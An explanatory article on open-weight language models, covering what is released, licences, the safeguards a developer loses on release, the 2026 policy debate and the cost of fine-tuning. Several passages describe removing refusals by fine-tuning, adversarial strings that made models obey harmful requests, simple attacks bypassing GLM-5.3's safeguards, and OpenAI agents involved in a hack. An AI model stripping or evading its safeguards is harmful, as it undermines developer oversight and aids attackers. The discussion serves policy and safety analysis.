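# Open-source language models: effects on safety, access and the democratisation of AI research

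## What is released when a language model is opened

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use these models through a website or an app, while the model stays on its developer's computers. Some developers instead publish the model so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta did this with Llama, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do it with their flagship models. People usually call these models "open source". Supporters value the practice because it puts AI in more hands, which is also largely why critics worry about it. How far either side is right depends partly on what the developer releases, which is often less than "open source" suggests.

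### Weights, training and inference

The developer publishes a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what the model outputs for any given input. Ergo, a model that Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion of them. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a page in a software directory, lists three versions of the download, from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, which differ in how precisely they record each weight. The largest stores each weight in two bytes.

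The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token. A token is the unit of text a model takes in and produces, roughly three quarters of an English word. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. After pretraining, it can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

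Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Some fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers. Another kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Post-training is the industry's name for all training after pretraining. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and reports that the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, usually for a tiny fraction of what pretraining cost.

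Inference means running the trained model. The computer passes the user's text through the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The weights do not change during inference. Running a model of Ergo's size takes a server with several high-end chips, though the smaller open models run on a laptop.

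### One request by two routes

Safeguards against harmful use are located in different places. Suppose someone asks a model for working code to break into a company's payroll system.

On a closed service, the request travels to the developer's computers, either from a chat window or through an API, which lets other programs send requests. It comes from an account, often one linked to a payment card. A filter may screen the text before the main model processes it. The model will probably refuse, because the developer has fine-tuned it on examples of requests to decline. A second filter may check the reply before the user sees it. If the developer keeps logs, staff who notice the same account trying thirty rewordings can close it. If one of those rewordings works, they can change the filter or retrain the model, and every user of the service gets the fix.

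To use a downloadable model, the person downloads the weights once, typically from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and loads them into a free inference program. (Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) names SGLang and vLLM, the two most popular such programs, for Ergo.) The request never leaves the person's machine. The model may well give the same refusal, since its weights are the same. But the developer has no filter or log there and no account to close, so it doesn't see the thirty rewordings. If all thirty fail, the person can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance and try again.

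The second route also has legitimate uses. A hospital may choose it to summarise a patient's notes because the notes stay in the building.

### Degrees of openness

Publishing the weights is only one of several things a developer can do, and each further item it releases lets users do more.

| What the developer makes available | Run | Alter | Inspect | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | On the developer's or a partner's computers, for as long as the service lasts | Through instructions, or through a fine-tuning service if the developer sells one | Replies only | No |
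| Weights | On the user's own or rented hardware, indefinitely | By fine-tuning, or by editing the weights directly | The weights and the calculations inside the model | No |
| Weights with code | As above | As above, with the developer's own training methods | Also the training procedure and the tests behind published scores | No, for want of the data |
| Weights with code and data | As above | As above, or by retraining on different data | Also the text the model learned from | In principle, with enough computing power |

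"Open source" has a settled meaning for ordinary software, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains. In 2024 it published a counterpart for AI, the Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

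The definition lets some training data stay private, which was its most disputed provision. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must share any data that others may legally copy and pass on, and must say where to get public web data and data that third parties supply or sell. It must describe data it cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Critics wanted all the data released, arguing that outsiders cannot fully check a model without it. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields like medicine.

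Others make the opposite objection, that weights under an open licence, with some code for fine-tuning, ought to count as open source, because a programmer who wants to change a model starts from the weights and hardly ever from a fresh pretraining run. The Open Source Initiative partly agrees, since it denies that training data are the equivalent of source code. But in its explanation of open weights, it argues that without the training code and an account of the data, nobody outside can trace where a bias or a fault came in. The objection seems right for people who only want to adapt a model, but it is much weaker for people who want to audit one.

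The Linux Foundation, which supports many of the largest open-source software projects, backs a different scheme. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness (how many of the materials a developer releases) from openness (whether their licences are free of restrictions), since the word "open" is used for both. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture (the design of its network), the final weights, and documentation that includes test results and a summary of the data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, along with the evaluation data. Class I, "Open Science", also requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier stages of training.

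The Linux Foundation's framework disqualifies any release that has a required component under a restrictive licence, but it recognises different grades of completeness. A common type of release, with well-documented weights under an unrestricted licence but no training code, can therefore qualify as an "Open Model" under the framework without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source".

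Few well-known models meet the stricter standard. When volunteers tested the Initiative's definition on existing models, Google's T5 passed, as did Pythia, OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder, which all came from research groups. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, including more recent ones, and finds that none includes the account of its data that the Initiative requires. Exceptions include Switzerland's Apertus, whose makers published its weights, data and code.

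Developers have several reasons to release only the weights. Laws that permit training on a text often restrict redistributing it, and privacy law protects some of the rest of the data. The data recipe is also a trade secret. Any company can still call its model open source, and White and colleagues repeat the charge of "openwashing" against companies that do so without releasing what the label implies. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) judges that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support" and that the meaning of open source in AI is unresolved. Most of these systems are more precisely called open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its code and either its training data or enough information about the data to rebuild it.

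### Licences

Having a model's file does not by itself give someone permission to use it. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, is the usual example of a permissive one. It allows anyone to use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices and mark the files they have changed.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 allows free commercial use, but with conditions. Users must follow an acceptable-use policy, which bans military applications among other things. They may not use the model's outputs to improve any other language model. A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. With Llama 3.1, Meta began to let developers train other models on the outputs if the new model's name starts with "Llama", but it kept the use policy and the 700-million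 threshold. These terms may never matter to a small clinic or a university laboratory, but they conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, which is why White and colleagues class Llama 2's licence as not open source.

In practice, licensing is less clear than this comparison suggests. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. They also describe people fine-tuning models with restrictive licences and publishing the results under Apache 2.0 without the right to do so. Even when a developer has the right to use Apache 2.0, the licence was written for software and weights are data, which White and colleagues call an untested legal grey area. On 28 May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and the chipmaker Nvidia plans to use it for several model families. Other developers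 still write their own terms, as Amazon did for Ergo.

### Controls that end with release

A licence works mainly on organisations that have something to lose in court. The technical controls described above are a separate matter, and a developer gives most of them up when it publishes weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, went through an existing set of safety procedures looking for the places where it assumes a developer still in charge. Their document is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, so it can hardly count as a hostile account. Between that document and the two routes above, the losses come to these:

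- The developer can no longer monitor use. It cannot see who runs the model or for what, spot a pattern of abuse, or trace a particular misuse back to a person.
- Its filters on requests and replies stay behind on its own servers. Someone running a copy elsewhere can add filters or leave them out.
- It cannot refuse or close an account, because a downloaded copy needs none.
- It cannot recall the model or force a repair. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.
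- It cannot make sure that outputs carry a label or watermark identifying them as AI-generated, since users can run the model without the labelling software and fine-tune away any marking habit in the weights.

These losses apply to copies outside the developer's control. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter and log traffic and close accounts, much as a closed service does. Amazon, for instance, gives away Ergo's weights and also sells access to the model on its own cloud. But if one host turns a person away, they can go to another or download the weights.

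The released weights include whatever the developer trained into them, such as the tendency to refuse certain requests. They also keep the model's gaps in ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released that model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can change both, by removing refusals to expose abilities the model still has or by trying to teach it skills it never learned. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken refusals. They also note that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune that deliberate misuse of them is mostly within reach of well-resourced groups.

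Publishing a model is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later.

### A short timeline

The leak of the first Llama's weights showed how easily a developer can lose control of a model file. The largest open-weight model is now about sixteen times the size of BLOOM.

- July 2022: BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its licence restricted some uses, so White and colleagues class it as "source-available" and not as open.
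- February 2023: Meta offered the weights of the first Llama to approved researchers. Someone leaked them online within about a week. In July, Meta made Llama 2 available for general download.
- January 2025: DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, under the permissive MIT licence.
- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
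- July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and describes it as the first open model to reach that scale.
- September 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a licence of its own, an entry in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, shows.
- October 2026: the French company Mistral published Large 4, with 1 trillion parameters, after three weeks of extra training that raised its coding and cyber defence scores, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported.
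- November 2026: Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates this to 4 November, twelve days after the company began offering the model through its own services.
- December 2026: Amazon (2026) released Ergo on the first of the month, citing customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

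## Arguments for and against releasing weights

In July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Much of the AI industry signed a letter defending open weights, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a reply. Together, the two documents contain most of the claims that people still argue about. Evidence can count for or against many of these, such as the claim that defenders gain more than attackers from a public model.

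### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 rattled Silicon Valley because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. American officials suspected its developer, Moonshot, of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling this theft and raising the prospect of sanctions. Masnick doubts the accusation, partly because Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly copied, had not been out for long.

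The industry had reason to take such threats seriously after the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models in June. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned that open models could be next.

The first version of Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, had 25 signatories. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. In their view, this creates competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, while customers can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can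 find and fix faults in models they can inspect. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace.

In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights increase this risk, but that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping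 "industrial-scale" distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides agree on quite a lot. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. Both sides want targeted legal remedies for abusive distillation, though the signatories put more stress on the ordinary uses of distillation. They differ more over timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test for dangers before release.

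Amodei also rejects two claims that he attributes to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. But "necessarily" is his word, and the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. The two sides still disagree about who has to produce evidence first, the developer who wants to publish or the official who wants to stop publication.

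### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells the chips that most people use to run models, so it profits when more organisations run their own. Microsoft (2026) posted a later copy of the letter with far more signatories, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and many companies that host open models or build products on them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by early August. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed only after their absence had become news.

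Anthropic did not sign. It sells access to closed models, has never released an open-weight one, and filed in October to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). Axios named David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. Masnick complains that Anthropic could get much of the benefit of a ban without one, because its proposals on chips and distillation would weaken the best open models. However, Amodei had set out his fears about authoritarian states and misuse six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed, and the tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

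These interests are a good reason to check each side's evidence, but they cannot tell anyone which side is right.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant risk of releasing weights is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web search and other tools. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

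Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a risk from open models. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not establish how much danger openness had added, though this does not show that the models were safe.

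They assessed marginal risk in two cases and reached different conclusions. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged it low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable. Open image models let people with no special skill make such pictures of a specific person, some of these models run on a phone, and users can easily get around the safeguards. Marginal risk can therefore be a reason not to release some models.

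Research on bioweapons shows why it matters to compare language models with the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published by AI as Normal Technology, notes that an MIT study examined what people could learn about bioweapons from language models without comparing it with what they could find online. The research institute RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison and found that people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with the internet alone. However, both of these studies date from early 2024 or before, and today's models are far more capable.

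One good objection to comparing a new model's risk with that of models already available is that the baseline keeps changing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned to behave maliciously before release and concluded was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues call this a "moving target" because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so twenty small increases in risk could add up to a large one that nobody approved. They propose instead setting conditions for each level of capability, with stricter ones for more advanced models.

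Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the chance of revealing techniques, goals and targets to the company running a closed model had discouraged attackers, and that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, removed that deterrent. If so, an open model can add a lot of risk even when a closed model is just as capable. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that monitoring is less useful than it sounds, since a request to find a vulnerability looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender.

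A controlled trial could test the argument by giving one group web search, another a closed model with its safeguards, and a third an open model with its refusals removed. If the third group did no better than the others at a dangerous task, the marginal risk would be low. Investigations of real attacks could test Saxe's point, for instance by checking whether criminals switch to open models after losing accounts with closed ones. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use such tools, but they might have managed without them.

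### Irreversibility

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) worry mainly about those dangers in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They write that a release has no "undo" function and that anyone who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to avoid the corrected version. Tests before release offer limited assurance, because users can later fine-tune the model or connect it to tools that the testers never tried.

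Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". A developer could first give vetted researchers access, then offer the model through an API, and publish the weights once safeguards and society's defences have improved.

Withholding weights because of unknown dangers could hold back every model forever, since no test can rule such dangers out. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should instead permit powerful open models by default, unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and that they should weigh proven risks against the benefits. But when a mistake cannot be undone, proof of the risk may arrive too late to be of use. Delay also causes permanent losses, since a clinic that goes without a useful model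 for six months cannot recover the benefits it would have had in that time.

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that waiting *n* months costs the public a benefit of *b* a month. There is also a probability *p* that, during those months, testers discover a danger that would have caused a loss of *L*, and the developer holds the model back. Waiting pays on average when

*pL* > *nb*.

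Suppose, for illustration, that each month of delay forgoes $10 million in benefits (*b*), and that a six-month delay (*n*) might prevent a $5 billion loss (*L*). Waiting then costs $60 million. If the probability that waiting prevents the loss (*p*) is 1%, waiting avoids an expected loss of $50 million, so the developer should release the weights now. If it is 2%, waiting avoids an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer should wait. The break-even probability is 60 ÷ 5,000, or 1.2%. Reasonable people could easily disagree over whether the probability is 1% or 2%, which helps explain why the debate is hard to settle.

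Here, *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the chance that someone finds the danger in time and the developer acts on it. If both chances are 10%, *p* is 1%. Doubling the second chance raises *p* to 2% and reverses the decision. Waiting is worth much less if nobody uses the time to look for dangers.

The model leaves out several things:

- Waiting can help even if testers discover nothing new about the model, because defenders can use the time to prepare.
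- The benefit *b* should include only what the weights add. If the public can use the model through an API in the meantime, *b* may be small. It also changes over time, since newer models soon make an older one less valuable.
- The people who gain from a release may not be the people who suffer the loss.
- A rival may release a similar model anyway.

The chance that a rival will immediately publish an equivalent model makes the decision matter less but doesn't change which choice is better, although people often treat it as a decisive reason to release. If the rival does publish, the public gets the benefits and the harms whatever the first developer does. If the probability of this is *r*, the expected benefits and harms of the first developer's release are both multiplied by 1 − *r*.

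The rival argument also depends on the premise that the rival's model would be worse for the public. Hedlin (2026) defends this premise in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, arguing that American labs are better placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and that if they withdraw, more dangerous Chinese models will spread in their place. American labs have many rivals. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes how Z.ai began offering that model on 13 June, while the industry was still reacting to the American restrictions on Fable 5. Whether American open models would be safer depends on whether their safeguards can survive tampering, and researchers have so far found none that withstand every attack.

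The best evidence on whether irreversibility justifies delaying release would be a record of what people learn about models after release. If people often discovered, within months, serious dangers that would have changed the developer's decision, that would support waiting. A long run of releases of powerful models without such discoveries would suggest that they are unlikely, though it could not rule out a rare and very large loss.

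### Attackers and defenders

Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software such as Linux, where many programmers find and fix flaws before criminals can do much with them. Seger and colleagues doubt that the comparison holds. They draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who list five things that determine whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more:

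- how likely each side was to get the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can understand and use it
- how many extra people will work on defences
- whether effective fixes exist
- how hard it is to spread those fixes

Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find a flaw without help, while a programmer can usually repair it completely and send the repair to users automatically. A flaw in an AI model is harder to repair because developers often cannot tell which part of the model causes it, further training may fix it only partly, and downloaded copies do not update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increasingly favour attackers as AI models become more capable.

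The signatories claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of safety research require access to the weights, and that safety filters on closed models can make some research impossible. But Seger and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Openness helped outsiders find the weakness, but it would have helped an attacker just as much. The closed developers could at least change the systems they ran. The signatories' claim would be much stronger if openness produced a safeguard that users could not remove from downloaded copies.

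Cybersecurity differs because defenders mainly use AI to repair ordinary software, where fixes can spread quickly. Security filters on closed models can also block defenders' questions. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Hugging Face investigated a hack by OpenAI agents in July. Its questions about the incident set off these filters, so it relied on an open model.

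The strongest case for restricting access, at least for a time, comes from Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai also began by limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but then published the weights. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its test measures how easily an attacker can get help, not how much damage follows.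 The head start that restricted access gives defenders may also be short, since AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the leading open model was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models and whose publication Interconnects AI signed the July letter, treated the warnings as a falsifiable prediction. In autumn 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. "Black October", a surge of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but is "nervous" about it, and expects an expensive change in how the software industry works.

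Lambert also explains why a vulnerability is not enough to cause a disaster. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and the attack would stop working once users installed a fix. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Lambert, wrote in late October that most of the important hacks so far had come from security testers and well-meaning hackers, so there had been no major damage. He considers this lucky and does not expect it to last.

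The number of vulnerabilities found is thus a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it includes discoveries by both. Better measures are how quickly users install fixes compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaws, and how much damage investigators can trace to open models. The letter's case would be weaker if damage kept growing even as defenders used the same models, and stronger if the surge passed and left software harder to attack. The outcome also depends on money and effort spent outside AI companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert resources from upgrading vulnerable systems.

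The case for caution is stronger in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. Human immune systems can't be updated automatically as software can, so biology does badly on the last two items of Shevlane and Dafoe's list.

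The best reply is that a lack of information may not be what stops most would-be attackers. They also need materials and laboratory skill, and governments can control access to those directly. Özcan and colleagues suggest more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Both the risk and the safeguard should be tested before a real attack occurs. Laboratory trials could show whether an unrestricted model helps beginners complete the difficult steps, and mock orders could show whether the screening works.

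The balance differs between fields, so it makes little sense to demand one answer for all open models. A developer could publish a model that is good at programming but leave dangerous biology out of its training data, though this works only if users cannot easily add that knowledge themselves.

### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that urged caution, also gives what may be the best argument for openness. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and to treat the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor*. If a few companies own the only capable models, those companies, or a government that controls them, can decide who may use the models, at what price, and which requests to refuse.

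When the United States imposed restrictions in June 2026, foreign users lost access to Anthropic's best models. A model on their own computers would have kept working. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, makes a similar case for activists under authoritarian governments. These activists have good reason to prefer a model that sends no record of their questions to a company, but the article surely goes too far in calling open weights the one thing that lets them fight back.

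Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, since anyone can modify a model that refuses too much or too little. They also worry about many products depending on one model, because a single fault could then affect all of them. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that exposed a vast number of computers at once. Customised models may fail in more varied ways, although they can still inherit faults from the model they are all built on.

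But releasing a model does not give people the means to make the next one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and they think open weights are unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised chips. Users therefore still depend on a few well-funded developers to keep releasing models. If those developers stop, existing copies will keep working but gradually fall behind. Nvidia's prominent role in the letter fits this pattern, since many open models could still run mostly on one company's chips.

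Even where open weights spread power, they may not spread it far. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers. Most people cannot modify a model any more than they can rewrite their phone's operating system. They might gain more from a say in how companies and governments use AI. In 2023, Seger and colleagues suggested democratic oversight of those decisions as one alternative to publishing weights. Oversight and open weights are compatible, but oversight takes years to build and can fail, whereas a downloaded model is useful straight away.

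Amodei mainly fears powerful AI controlled by an authoritarian state. Open weights can weaken a few American companies' hold on AI, but they can also give such a state a free copy of those companies' best models. They also do nothing about a powerful model that the state trains in secret.

If releasing weights spreads power, as some supporters argue, it should lead to more independent suppliers, lower prices and customers who can leave a provider that raises its fees or cuts them off. If most people instead use open models through the same few cloud companies, on those companies' terms, releasing weights will have shifted power without spreading it much.

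## Training experiments on the cost of a custom model

Open weights can spread power beyond the companies that publish them only if other organisations can afford to adapt them. A custom model is one adapted to a particular organisation, language or field. A law firm may want one that drafts in its house style, and a health ministry may want one that works in a language the large developers neglect. The computing for such a project can cost just a few dollars, because whoever released the weights has already paid for nearly all of it. Data, staff time and the machines to run the finished model usually cost far more, and widely reported figures leave out most of these costs.

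### The arithmetic of training

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. When a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in about two operations, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 family is a good example because Meta published the model sizes and the amount of training text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. The smallest model has 8 billion parameters, so pretraining it takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The H100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that many developers use for training, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run job, roughly 40% of its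 theoretical speed. At that rate, pretraining takes 500,000 GPU-hours.

Someone who downloads the finished model might fine-tune it on 20 million tokens, or 40,000 examples of 500 tokens each. By the same rule, this takes 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 40 minutes on a single H100. Pretraining takes 750,000 times as much computation because the text is 750,000 times as long.

At $3 per GPU-hour, pretraining costs $1.5 million and fine-tuning costs $2. The $3 rate is close to current prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. An index of market rents in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $2.80 in March, down from $6.62 in the second half of 2023. Small customers may pay more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported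 that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October while the median advertised price was $3.53, though the two figures come from different samples.

GPU rental prices also fluctuate. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, whereas The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut. These changes matter a great deal to someone pretraining a model, but doubling the price adds $2 to the fine-tuning job.

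The rule underestimates the computing time for small models. Meta (2024) reported 1.46 million H100 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly three times the 500,000 estimated above. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $4.4 million. The estimate is much closer for the largest model in the family, with 405 billion parameters, at about 25 million hours compared with the 30.84 million Meta reported. The rule leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require, and small models may use the chips less fully. Even if the fine-tuning job took three times as long as estimated, it would take only two hours and cost $6.

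### LoRA and QLoRA

The 40-minute job would not fit in the memory of a single H100. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the usual method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each one: the weight itself, the latest adjustment, and running averages of earlier adjustments. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, gets around this by training a small number of new weights and leaving the original ones alone. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Take a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA works on it as follows:

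1. Freeze *W*, so that training cannot change it.
2. Add two thin matrices. *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a matrix *BA* of the same shape as *W*. The number 16 is the rank, which the person training the model chooses.
3. Fill *A* with small random numbers and *B* with zeros. *BA* is then zero everywhere, so the model starts out behaving exactly as it did before.
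4. Train the model on the new examples, using *W* + *BA* wherever it previously used *W*, and adjust only *A* and *B*. (Most implementations also multiply *BA* by a fixed scaling factor.)
5. When training ends, either add *BA* to *W* permanently, so that the model costs no more to run than the original, or save *A* and *B* as a separate small file, called an adapter.

Together, *A* and *B* contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The records of past adjustments shrink in the same proportion. The 8-billion-parameter model then needs about 16 gigabytes for its frozen weights, at two bytes each, plus some working memory.

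LoRA limits what the model can learn. *BA* has as many entries as *W*, but all of them come from combining 16 patterns, so it cannot represent many possible changes to *W*. This seems to matter little when the aim is a new format, tone or narrow skill, and more when the model must absorb a large body of new material. LoRA also saves less arithmetic than memory. Every token still has to pass through *W*, and the training signal has to pass back through it, so the number of operations falls by only about a third.

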